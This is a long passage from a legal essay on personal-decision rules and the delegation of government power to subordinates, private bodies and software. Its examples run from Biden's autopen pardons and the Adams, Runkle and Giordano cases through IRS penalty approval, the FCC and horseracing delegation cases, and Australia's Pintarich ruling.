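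Lawyers rejected the objection to signing pardons by machine. The Constitution's pardon clause does not mention signatures, and Stanford's Bernadette Meyler told PolitiFact that a pardon could even be oral. According to The Express Tribune, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that a pardon need not be in writing.

Biden told The New York Times in 2025, "I made every decision." He said he had approved the clemency orally and that staff used the autopen because so many people were involved (Jacobson, 2025, *No, Donald Trump can't unilaterally revoke Biden 'autopen' pardons*). Biden and his aides told the newspaper that, for the large groups of prisoners, he had set the criteria but had not approved each name.

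Biden's former chief of staff told the Republican-led House Oversight Committee that he did not know who was in charge of the autopen, and the committee wrote in its report that proper use was "impossible to verify" without better records, according to The Daily Signal's *What's Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?*. The committee had no direct evidence that staff had acted without authority, according to The New York Sun's *Trump Declares All Biden Documents Signed With Autopen To Be Null* (2025).

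On December 2, 2025, Trump declared every document that Biden's administration had signed by autopen "null, void, and of no further force or effect." The declaration mattered mainly for the pardons, since a President can revoke most of a predecessor's executive orders anyway. Lawyers told Jacobson that no President can undo a completed pardon, citing an 1869 federal ruling. Brian Kalt, a law professor at Michigan State University, said that if the government prosecuted someone Biden had pardoned, the Justice Department would have to prove that Biden had not authorized the pardon. Frank Bowman of the University of Missouri thought Biden's own statement settled the question.

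In June 2025, Trump ordered an investigation into autopen use by Biden and his aides. By March 2026, federal prosecutors in Washington had dropped a criminal inquiry because they never found a "legal hook," a source told CBS News (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). The case never reached a grand jury (Washington Examiner, *DOJ quietly closes autopen investigation targeting Biden and aides*). But a senior Justice Department official told Rabinowitz and Reid of CNN that the department was still investigating the aides, though not Biden. In July 2026, *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon Amid Outcry* (Bryant, 2026) quoted Trump as saying "I respect that" about Fauci's pardon, though he still mentioned the autopen as the one possible doubt. No court appears to have ruled on whether the autopen affected any of the pardons.

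### Proving who decided

The important fact in this dispute is what Biden said to a few aides, who are also the main witnesses. Courts usually avoid such inquiries by presuming, absent clear evidence to the contrary, that officials did their duties properly. This presumption of regularity would favor Biden's pardons, but judges can withhold it. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents conduct by the current administration that has led courts to do so.

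The Justice Department's 1926 advice on postmasters required a record showing that each appointment was the President's own choice. In 1954 the department suggested that the President hand-sign a memorandum naming everyone whose commission should carry the printed signature. Biden's staff recorded some oral decisions in emails, but the House committee objected that an email could not prove the President had made the decision.

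Schemmel (2026) reports in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* that Biden's clemency decisions also left Justice Department officials struggling to interpret and correct grants that had bypassed the usual vetting. Confusion about what a grant meant does not show that someone other than Biden made it, but normal vetting would have left more witnesses and documents.

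### Signatures on automated decisions

An agency can fully automate its work and still formally comply with a rule that requires only an official's signature. If a statute requires a regional director to sign every building permit, software could assess the applications, write the permits and print the director's name under a standing instruction, and the permits would look the same as before. If the statute instead required the director to decide each application, those permits would be unlawful, but a challenger would have to prove how the agency produced them.

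The 2005 opinion does not allow a President to give a standing instruction of this kind for bills, because a President who told an aide to sign whatever a model recommended would have delegated the decision. The defect would matter less for approvals than for vetoes. A bill with an invalid signature would usually become law anyway after ten days. A bill that the model had "vetoed" would usually become law too, because the President had never decided to return it.

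Biden's group clemency is a harder case, because he chose the criteria and others applied them. Presidents have long granted mass amnesties after wars without signing a pardon for each person, so a President could probably let software find the prisoners who meet a fixed test, such as having served ten years for a drug offense. If the test were whether a prisoner still posed a danger, the software would make most of the decision.

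Software could at least leave better evidence of an official's review than the autopen did, because a case-management system can record when the official opened a file and how long they spent on it before approving. If the records showed 300 permits approved in an hour, the official would have trouble claiming to have considered each one. Legislators who want a person to decide could require agencies to keep these records and disclose them to anyone who challenges a decision.

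## Decisions that a named official must make personally

Under a personal-decision rule, only the official named in the law may make the decision, and merely signing it is not enough. A subordinate's decision is invalid even if the named official would have agreed with it. Such rules are exceptions, because a law that gives a power to a minister or department head usually lets thousands of staff use it.

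### Ministers and their civil servants

Under the Carltona principle in English law, a civil servant's decision usually counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. The principle comes from a wartime dispute over a factory whose requisition a senior civil servant at the Ministry of Works had ordered. The company argued that one of the Commissioners of Works, who held the power under the regulations, should have decided in person. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1943, reasoning that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them." Bamzai (2018), in *The Attorney General and Early Appointments Clause Practice*, found that early American attorneys general similarly treated some deputies as the "shadow" of the officer they served, with no separate legal authority.

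Parliament can exclude the principle. The Immigration Act 1971 did so in three places, each time giving the Home Secretary a power and stating that nobody acting under his authority could use it. It is harder to decide whether a court should infer such a restriction when a statute does not state one.

The detention without trial of suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland raised the question of whether a minister had to make such decisions personally. A 1972 order allowed detention "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism. In July 1973 a junior minister signed the order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of the republican party Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape twice and was sentenced to a total of four and a half years for the attempts. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion that had been released under the rule opening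 government papers after 30 years. In it, a government lawyer warned that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each detention himself.

Adams won his appeal to the UK Supreme Court in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Lord Kerr, writing for all five judges, relied mainly on the wording of the 1972 order. One paragraph gave the Secretary of State the power to make a detention order, and another let junior ministers sign it. The separate rule on signing would have been odd if junior ministers could also make the order. He also thought that Parliament would have wanted the Secretary of State to decide personally whether to lock someone up indefinitely without trial. The workload would have been manageable, since a later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, considered every such order himself. Because the detention was unlawful, Adams could not be guilty of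 trying to escape from lawful custody, and the court quashed both convictions. Parliament legislated in 2023 to reverse the ruling.

Lord Kerr contrasted the case with an earlier one about minimum terms for prisoners serving life sentences. Judges had let junior ministers set those terms partly because there were 274 such cases in 1990 alone. A court will therefore more readily require an official to act personally in rare, grave decisions than in the high-volume work that agencies have most reason to automate.

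Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) read the judgment as casting doubt on how far the principle still applies. Both sides had assumed, without proof, that William Whitelaw, then Secretary of State, had not considered Adams's case. *The Supreme Court’s misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020), published by the British think tank Policy Exchange, argued that the judges had misunderstood what happened and noted that they never named the minister who signed the order.

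### The President's judgment on a court-martial

American courts generally presume that a department head's official acts are the President's. The Supreme Court made an exception for Benjamin Runkle, an army major. In 1872 a court-martial convicted him over his handling of federal money for the bureau that helped freed slaves in Kentucky, and sentenced him to dismissal, a fine and prison. In peacetime, nobody could carry out an officer's dismissal until the President had seen the whole proceedings and confirmed the sentence.

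Secretary of War William Belknap wrote an order approving the sentence, which mentioned the President only to say that he was "pleased to remit" everything except the dismissal. In 1877 President Hayes reviewed the case as unfinished business and disapproved the conviction. When Runkle later claimed extra pay for long service, the government demanded back the $23,585.62 it had paid him since Hayes's order.

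The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Runkle in *Runkle v. United States* (1887). The President could take advice on a court-martial, the Court said, but the judgment "must be his own judgment, and not that of another," and the record had to show positively that it was. Belknap's order left open the possibility that President Grant had never considered the conviction, so Runkle had never legally left the army. He kept his pay and received the increase.

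The government could soon meet this standard by adding one phrase to a standard form. In *United States v. Page* (1891), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the President must decide personally but need not sign anything. In *United States v. Fletcher* (1893), the Court accepted another order signed only by the Secretary of War as enough to show the President's judgment. The order stated that the proceedings had gone to the Secretary "for the action of the President" and that they "are approved."

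### The Attorney General's approval of a wiretap

The closest precedent for a machine that predicts an official's decisions comes from a drug investigation. In 1968 Congress made wiretapping a crime in most circumstances. Federal investigators could ask a judge for permission only if the Attorney General, or a specially designated Assistant Attorney General, had authorized the request. The law professor who drafted the bill told a House committee that the government would sometimes lose a case because no senior official was available, and would have to accept that.

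In October 1970 prosecutors in Maryland wanted to tap the telephone of a suspect named Giordano while Attorney General John Mitchell was away. Mitchell's executive assistant reviewed the request, concluded from the Attorney General's past decisions that he would approve it, and had his initials put on a memorandum. Someone else signed the authorizing letter in the name of Will Wilson, an Assistant Attorney General who had not reviewed the request.

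In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that wiretap recordings could not be used at trial because the Attorney General's executive assistant, rather than the Attorney General or a specially designated Assistant Attorney General, had approved the wiretap application. A general statute let the Attorney General delegate his functions, but Congress had made wiretap applications depend on the "mature judgment of a particular, responsible Department of Justice official." By five votes to four, the Court also excluded recordings from a later extension that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved himself, because investigators had used the first recordings to obtain it.

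The ruling did not depend on whether the assistant had predicted Mitchell's decision correctly. A model trained on an official's past decisions, like the "cognitive proxy" that Rozenshtein describes, would have the same role as the assistant. Under a statute like this one, even a perfect prediction would not count as the official's approval, though the official could still read the model's recommendation and adopt it.

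On the same day, in *United States v. Chavez*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered two more wiretaps whose papers wrongly named Wilson as the approving official. Mitchell had personally approved the tap on Chavez's telephone, so the Court held that the error alone did not require excluding those recordings. His assistant had approved the tap on a man named Fernandez, and the Court excluded those recordings. Justice Douglas dissented on the Chavez tap, noting that Mitchell had acknowledged approving it only in an affidavit filed after the defendants challenged the evidence. The lower court had worried that, if judges excused false paperwork, an Attorney General could keep quiet about a wiretap that proved embarrassing.

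### Tax penalties without a supervisor

Under section 6751(b) of the US tax code, software can remove a human step without breaking the rule that requires it. The provision, enacted in 1998, bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from imposing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first determined it has "personally approved (in writing)" that determination. Congress wanted to stop agents from threatening unjustified penalties to pressure taxpayers to settle.

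The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) accept any writing that shows the supervisor's assent to a penalty, without requiring a signature or particular words. Commenters had asked for digital signatures with timestamps, but the agency said such formalities would hinder appropriate penalties. In one of its examples, the approval is valid even though the supervisor gives it after the taxpayer has agreed to the penalty. Some courts have required earlier approval, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle a growing conflict over the approval provision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval* (2026).

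An IRS supervisor's refusal to approve a penalty does not necessarily stop it. If the case reaches the Tax Court, an IRS lawyer can propose the same penalty again and get approval from the lawyer's own supervisor, so the approval requirement is a weak human veto.

The statute also exempts several penalties by name, such as those for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means." The Tax Court interpreted that phrase in 2019 in the case of Craig and Maria Walquist. The couple had subtracted $87,648 from their income as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction," according to Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019). An IRS program calculated that they owed $13,832 more tax and added a 20 percent penalty of $2,766. When they ignored its first letter, the program sent a formal notice without any examiner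 having reviewed the penalty.

The court held that this penalty needed no supervisor's approval. The penalty applies when someone understates their tax by more than a fixed threshold, and the program had only done the arithmetic. The court added that a penalty nobody had reviewed could hardly be a "bargaining chip." The couple were poor representatives of the taxpayers the rule protects, because they had made frivolous arguments and refused to take part in the proceedings.

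Under the 2024 regulations, a penalty is automatic, and so exempt from supervisory approval, if an IRS program generates the notice proposing it. It stops being automatic only if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the challenge. A taxpayer who replies only to ask for more time still gets no human review. The IRS argued that if it wrongly ignored a challenge, approval would be impossible, because the statute requires approval by the supervisor of the individual who determined the penalty, and no individual had determined it.

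A personal decision by an official matters most for penalties that depend on judgment. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Legislative Recommendation #34* (2024), from an independent office within the IRS, objects to automated penalties for negligence, meaning a failure to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the tax laws. An IRS program proposes this penalty when its data suggest that a taxpayer has left out income reported by an employer or bank for the second year in a row. The program cannot determine whether the income form contained an error or went to the wrong address. Taxpayers who have moved may never see the notice that gives them a chance to explain.

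The Advocate argues that a computer cannot judge a taxpayer's state of mind. That is true of a program that only matches forms, but a current language model could read a taxpayer's letters and reach a reasoned view on negligence. The regulation's definition would not prevent the IRS from treating the result as "automatically calculated." A court might still reject that treatment, because the decision against the Walquists relied on a fixed formula and the statute uses the word "calculated." The Advocate wants Congress to exclude negligence from the exception, and the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025) repeats the request, according to Federal Tax Procedure (2026).

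Most tax penalties are already automated. In fiscal year 2023 the IRS imposed 38.2 million income-tax penalties on individuals, estates and trusts, and about 36 million were of types that the statute exempts by name from human approval. For simple penalties like these, requiring approval would add cost and probably catch few mistakes.

### Why courts rarely ask how an official decided

Courts will not examine how carefully a supervisor reviewed a penalty before approving it. The IRS wanted to penalize Computer Sciences Corporation, a technology company, over a disallowed capital loss of $651.2 million. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Computer Sciences Corporation*, the company conceded that the supervisor had signed four documents approving the penalty. According to The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written supervisory approval requirement for penalty*, it argued that he had not "meaningfully" reviewed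 the examiner's recommendation because he had never considered a possible defense. The court found his written approval sufficient. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Approval, Reasoned Decision Making, and the Limits of APA Review* (2025) explains the court's four independent reasons for rejecting the argument that the general standards for agency decisions applied to his approval.

Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock, under a statute that required a "full hearing." The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and arguments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that, if this was true, his order was invalid, because "the one who decides must hear." It added that subordinates could collect and analyze the evidence, as long as he considered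 it.

Wallace then testified that he had dipped into the bulky record, read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the argument, and talked to his staff. The Court accepted this in 1938 but cancelled the order because the agents had not had fair notice of the government's case. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that the trial judge should not have allowed lawyers to question Wallace about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. It reasoned that courts do not question judges about how they reached their rulings, and that they owe administrators the same respect.

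An official who reads an AI summary of a file and approves the draft decision does something close to what Wallace did. The main difference is that people sifted the evidence for Wallace, and the Court was willing to trust them. It is unclear whether a court would trust software in the same way, and the 1941 ruling may prevent a challenger from ever raising the question.

The presumption of regularity makes the challenger's task even harder. In a 1926 case about the sale of seized German patents, the Supreme Court used it to assume that the official who had approved the sales knew the material facts. The presumption saves agencies from defending the thoroughness of every decision, but it also protects an official who made a decision without reading anything.

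Courts allow officials to be questioned about how they made a decision only in narrow circumstances. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a highway through a Memphis park, the Supreme Court said that judges could question officials after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior," or if the agency had made no formal findings and there was no other way to review its decision. In 2019 the Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as "contrived," relying partly on evidence from outside the official record, but it had earlier blocked the questioning of the Secretary of Commerce under oath.

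### Evidence that an official merely accepted a draft

In the successful cases, the proof came from the government's own papers. Belknap's wording helped Runkle, the executive assistant's affidavit helped Giordano, and a lawyer's old opinion alerted Adams. Records kept by an AI system could also provide proof, though some would be much more persuasive than others.

The strongest evidence would be a log showing that the official never opened the file. That would suggest that the official had not "heard" the case, as the 1936 decision requires. Government lawyers would probably reply that the 1941 decision also bars inquiry into how much an official studied the case. Challengers could answer that a log is a document, which can be read without questioning the official.

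Short review times are weaker evidence that an official failed to review a case personally. In 2003 a federal appeals court heard the case of an asylum seeker whose appeal had been decided by a single member of the immigration appeals board. The member had decided more than 50 cases that day, or about one every ten minutes. The court did not accept this as proof that the member had skipped the required review, though it said that evidence of a systematic violation would make a different case. An experienced official can decide a simple case quickly, and a longer time does not prove that the official spent it reviewing the file.

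Mistakes copied from the draft may be easier to use as evidence, because they appear in the decision itself. If an official signs an order that cites a nonexistent medical report or describes another applicant's injuries, a challenger can raise the mistake without asking for logs. One copied mistake might only show carelessness, but the same invented report in dozens of decisions would suggest that nobody was reading them.

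An agency could also test its reviewers by adding drafts with deliberate errors to their work and recording how many they approve. If an official approved most of them, the result would reveal little about any one applicant's case, but it could provide the evidence of a systematic violation that the appeals court found missing in 2003. Agencies have little reason to collect evidence against themselves, so the law would probably have to require these tests.

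## Delegating statutory power to subordinates, private bodies and software

Where no law requires a personal decision, an agency that wants to delegate a power to software must rely on rules that courts made for human recipients. Those rules cover whether Congress may give lawmaking power to an agency, whether an agency may pass its own power to another body, and whether a private body may exercise government power.

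The question of whether Congress may delegate power to an agency matters least for software. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have upheld very broad grants under this test, and the Supreme Court (2025) did so again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone subsidies. An agency that uses AI will therefore usually hold its power lawfully, and disputes are more likely to be about how the agency passes that power on.

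### Subordinates and outsiders

The leading case on subdelegation grew out of a 1996 law meant to bring competition to local telephone service. Established companies had to rent parts of their networks to rivals if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the rivals' service would suffer without them. One disputed part was the switch, which routes calls. The FCC found that rivals needed access to the switches serving homes and small businesses, mainly because a technician had to rewire each customer's line by hand to move it to a rival's switch. The cost of rewiring varied from place to place, so the FCC let state regulators make exceptions for particular markets, which the states had almost unlimited freedom to define. A company that objected could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to answer.

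In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this arrangement. It held that an agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates unless Congress showed that it wanted otherwise, as it had for the wiretap approvals in *Giordano*. But an agency may not give its decisions to outsiders, such as a state government or a private company, without positive evidence that Congress allowed it, and a statute's silence is not enough. The court reasoned that an agency clearly remains responsible for what its subordinates do, whereas the public may not know whom to blame for an outsider's decision. It added that outsiders may pursue goals that conflict with the statute.

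The FCC had argued that the states knew their local markets better. Stephenson (2021), who clerked for the judge who wrote the opinion, observes in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that the court did not engage with that argument. He reads the decision as requiring the agency to decide for itself even if someone else might have decided more accurately. An agency that defended an AI system as more accurate than its staff would face the same difficulty if a court treated the system as an outsider.

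Agencies can still use outside help. The official in charge of the Fire Island seashore in New York could refuse a federal vehicle permit to drivers without a permit from the neighboring town, because the town's view was relevant to his own decision. Another agency could pay a contractor to inspect residential treatment centers, because the agency itself decided which centers to certify. Outsiders can also give advice, but the D.C. Circuit warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decisions and call them advice, and that an agency cannot make an unlawful arrangement lawful by vaguely claiming to have the final say.

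Stephenson thinks the FCC's plan might have survived if the states had only sent in reports and recommendations, even if the FCC had then accepted nearly all of them. The FCC would have made an explicit decision each time, and a company could have challenged it. Many government uses of AI already work this way. According to Bell (2021), software at the Securities and Exchange Commission searches company filings for events that might point to insider trading, and an official reviews the results before the agency goes further.

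The wording of the statute also matters. Stephenson contrasts the telephone law, which required the FCC itself to determine which parts of the network rivals could use, with a welfare law that the Supreme Court interpreted in 1977. The welfare law defined unemployment "in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary," and the Court allowed the Secretary to set standards that left some choices to the states, such as whether to exclude workers involved in a labor dispute. The same difference could decide a case about software. If a statute requires an official to determine whether each applicant is disabled, it is hard to see how a program could do it alone. If the statute requires the official only to set standards for determining disability, the official might be able to adopt a tested program as the standard.

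### Private bodies and an agency's "say-so"

The private nondelegation doctrine requires an agency to supervise any private body that uses government power. Because the doctrine comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot waive it, although Congress can authorize an ordinary subdelegation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the modern rule to two cases about coal.

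In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, in agreements with miners, fix wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the producers could impose terms on competitors. Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld that law because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them.

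*Consumers' Research* concerned how much supervision of a private body is enough. The FCC runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and rural health care. Telephone companies pay into it at a rate that changes every quarter. A private nonprofit adds up the companies' expected revenue and estimates what the subsidies will cost, and the FCC uses these figures to set the rate. The challengers, led by the advocacy group Consumers' Research, argued that the nonprofit in practice set the rate because the FCC hardly ever changed its figures.

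The Court ruled 6–3 for the FCC. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion stressed that the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can review anything it does. The nonprofit may not make policy and must ask the FCC for guidance when a rule is unclear. Kagan wrote that even if the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures, it was enough that they could not take effect without the "agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given." She added that a low rejection rate might mean the FCC was not paying attention, but it might also mean that the FCC had discussed the figures with the nonprofit beforehand or that the estimates left little to dispute.

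This reasoning weakens the override rate, the share of cases in which a human reviewer departs from the software's recommendation, as evidence against agencies that use AI. An official who accepts 99 percent of a model's recommendations may be careless, but the model may also be good, or the staff may have corrected its instructions after finding earlier mistakes. A challenger would do better to invoke the D.C. Circuit's warning about rubber stamps. That warning concerns what a statute allows an agency to do, whereas the Supreme Court was deciding what the Constitution allows. Even so, government lawyers will surely quote "regardless of how freely given" in both kinds of case.

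The Court did not have to decide whether silence can count as approval. Under the FCC's regulations, the published rate becomes final if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, and the challengers said this let the nonprofit's figures take effect by default. Kagan answered that by then the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the rate. Decisions that software sends out unless an official stops them would not have had that earlier review.

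### A private body that enforces the law

The courts now disagree about whether government supervision of a private body can come after the body has acted. In 2020 Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety in thoroughbred racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, oversees the Authority.

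At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this arrangement violated the Constitution. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change or cancel the rules, and all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it.

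Courts have not agreed about enforcement. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority and its contractor can investigate people, demand documents, search stables and impose fines without FTC approval. By June 2026 the Authority had published 3,307 enforcement rulings. In one case, private investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had become illegal two weeks earlier. The investigators did not dispute that he had forgotten the buckets were there. He received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal.

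Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that these enforcement powers are unconstitutional. The FTC can review a penalty only after the Authority has investigated, charged and punished someone, and the penalty applies during the appeal unless a judge or the FTC suspends it. Many people will settle before the FTC sees the case. The FTC has no role when the Authority asks a court to order someone to stop breaking the rules. Duncan compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets, with the mayor reviewing the fines later. He thought anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. He also thought *Consumers' Research* did not change the result, because the telephone nonprofit's figures had no effect until the FCC acted on them.

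The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It relied on the FTC's power to review each penalty afresh and to write rules that restrict the Authority's investigations or require it to get permission before enforcing anything. Because the states challenged the law as a whole, they had to show that it had no constitutional application. Duncan answered that the FTC could not use a regulation to change the division of work that Congress had set by statute.

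In May 2026, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (Thornton, *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go*, 2026). The federal government has asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. Both requests were still pending when the Congressional Research Service described them on September 8. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold in the meantime, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), so the Authority can still enforce its rules in that circuit, except in Louisiana.

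The outcome will matter for companies that might run automated enforcement for an agency. If a contractor's system froze payments as soon as it detected suspected fraud, and an agency official heard appeals a month later, the human review would come too late under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the agency's power to review the freezes and write stricter rules for the contractor might be enough, even if the agency had never used it.

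### Whether software is a subordinate, an outsider or an instrument

These cases concern organizations run by people, and software resembles each kind of recipient in some respects. A program that adds up telephone companies' revenue forms is an instrument, like a calculator, and an official who uses it has not delegated power to anybody. But a program that makes judgments is more than an instrument. The FCC described the state regulators as fact-finders, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that description because the regulators were defining markets and applying a general standard to particular circumstances. A program that reads a medical file and concludes that the patient can return to work does something similar.

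An agency that builds and runs its own software looks more like a supervisor with a subordinate, because it remains responsible for the results. But agencies can often subdelegate only to certain recipients. The Commissioner of Social Security, for example, may delegate decisions to "officers and employees," and a program is neither. The agency's best argument would be that an employee holds the delegated power and uses the program as a tool, which is convincing only if the employee can reject its output.

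If a company hosts the model and controls its updates, the agency is dealing with an outsider. The private nondelegation doctrine would then apply to the company, because a court can ask whether the agency supervises the company without deciding how to classify the software.

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) was an early and detailed argument that existing doctrine lets agencies use machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in data. People have to write a machine-learning program's goal as a mathematical formula, such as minimizing the number of wrong predictions. Courts have accepted phrases as loose as "public interest" as sufficient guidance for an agency, so they could hardly object that a formula is too vague. The article also argued that the danger in *Carter Coal* was the producers' self-interest, whereas an algorithm has no business interests, and that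 the agency keeps control because officials choose the program's goal and can switch it off.

This argument is strong for the systems that Coglianese and Lehr mainly had in mind, which predict one outcome from data that an agency has selected. It fits current language models less well. A company trains such a model for its own purposes, and an agency later gives it instructions in ordinary prose. The company chose the formula used in training, so that formula is little evidence of what the agency or Congress wanted. The agency's written instructions could still supply guidance, and might well be more detailed than most statutes.

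A common objection to delegating power to software is that its reasoning can be opaque. *Sunshine Anthracite* requires authority and surveillance, and officials can hardly supervise a system if they cannot tell why it reached a result. Lawyers may also be unable to check its reading of the law. In *Addressing Disconnection*, an article on Australian law, Huggins notes that programmers commonly lack legal expertise, that a statute's legal meaning can differ from its ordinary meaning, and that a mistake in code can affect far more cases than one official's mistake. A person affected by the system may also struggle to prove that it was biased.

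Human subordinates are opaque too, and courts usually refuse to question them about how they reached a decision. An agency can run a program a thousand times on the same file, changing one fact each time, which nobody can do with a disability examiner. Opacity is therefore a good reason for courts to distrust a system that an agency has not tested, but a much weaker reason to treat all software as impossible to supervise.

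Settings chosen by a vendor create a more serious problem. Suppose a fraud-detection tool scores benefit claims from 0 to 100 and sends every claim above 70 to investigators. Raising the cutoff to 90 could spare thousands of people an investigation and let some fraud through. A vendor that picks the cutoff is therefore making policy, even if an official signs every letter. The arrangement begins to resemble the one in which the states defined the telephone markets. A vendor's update to the model can also change the results without any official deciding that they should change.

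A software vendor may have interests of its own. A company whose software scored bids for government contracts might also sell services to some of the bidders or compete with others. *Carter Coal* would then be relevant again. An agency can reduce these risks by adopting the terms that helped the FCC, under which the supplier may not make policy, must ask the agency when a rule is unclear, and must submit to the agency's review. Federal contracting rules impose further limits.

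Officials may also have a legal right to refuse but no practical way to use it. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC had a few projections to check each quarter and received them at least 30 days before the quarter began. An office with ten employees that receives 5,000 recommendations a day cannot review them in the same way. If the agency has dismissed the examiners who used to do the work, rejecting the software's output might mean making no decisions. Yet the office would seem to pass the Supreme Court's test, because nothing takes effect until an official approves it.

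The D.C. Circuit's approach suits this problem better. It objected that the FCC's oversight of the states was "neither timely nor assured," a complaint about how supervision would work in practice. A court could similarly ask how many cases each reviewer handles and whether the agency still employs anyone who could do the work without the software. But the D.C. Circuit gave little guidance on how to recognize a rubber stamp, which Stephenson considers a fair criticism of the opinion. Judges would have to draw that line for software largely without precedent.

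### Whose decision a computer's output is

American disputes about delegation concern whether the right person or body made a decision, on the assumption that somebody made one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian appeals court had to determine whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision at all.

Pintarich owed a large tax debt, including interest. In 2014 a tax official entered some details into a program that produced a standard letter. The letter said Pintarich could settle the debt by paying about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest, by the end of January 2015. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest, explaining that the official had never decided to cancel it and had not read the letter before it went out.

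Two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter had no such mental process behind it, so it did not bind the tax office. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He wrote that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional," and argued that the legal meaning of a decision had to change with the technology. In his view, the government should not be able to disown what looked like a decision by showing that no official had reached it.

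Kerr had the better argument on the facts. The majority's requirement of a human mind let the government escape a promise that a taxpayer had relied on, and the tax office had the best evidence of what its official was thinking. The majority's rule could help someone who received an automated demand for money, because that person could argue that nobody had decided to make it. But it could also leave people with nothing to challenge, if a court may review only a decision and the computer's output is not one. Huggins concludes that the mismatch between the legal meaning of a decision and the way agencies now work limits both judicial review and government accountability.

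The Australian Parliament had already avoided the problem in some fields by passing deeming provisions, which treat a computer's decision as an official's. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which count as the department head's own. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar provision for the immigration minister. It also lets the minister replace certain computer decisions with ones more favorable to the applicant.

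A deeming provision works much like the *Carltona* principle, except that no civil servant has to take part. It identifies someone who must answer for the decision and gives the person affected something to appeal. But it also removes a human veto, because the decision no longer depends on any human agreeing to it. The decision may still be wrong, and a court can still set it aside for a legal error. It is also unclear how deeming fits with Australian cases that require a decision-maker to give relevant matters an "active intellectual process." Huggins raises the difficulty of reconciling that requirement with reliance on automated systems but leaves it open.

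Pressure for reform grew after Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to unlawfully demand money from welfare recipients. In 2023 a royal commission, a type of public inquiry, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said agencies should tell people when they use automation, let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms, and give people a clear way to seek review. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

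A narrower reform, made by amendments to the Privacy Act, takes effect on December 10, 2026. Agencies and many businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, with personal information. An agency can meet this duty by updating its privacy policy, even if no official reviews individual cases.

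## Inherently governmental functions and AI vendors

An inherently governmental function is work that US federal law and policy reserve to government personnel. Agencies may not contract it out, however closely they supervise the contractor. Examples include conducting criminal investigations, awarding contracts and approving federal licenses. The rule is the closest thing in American law to a general list of work that government staff must do, but it was written to control outsourcing and is much less useful for limiting automation.

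### Where the rule comes from

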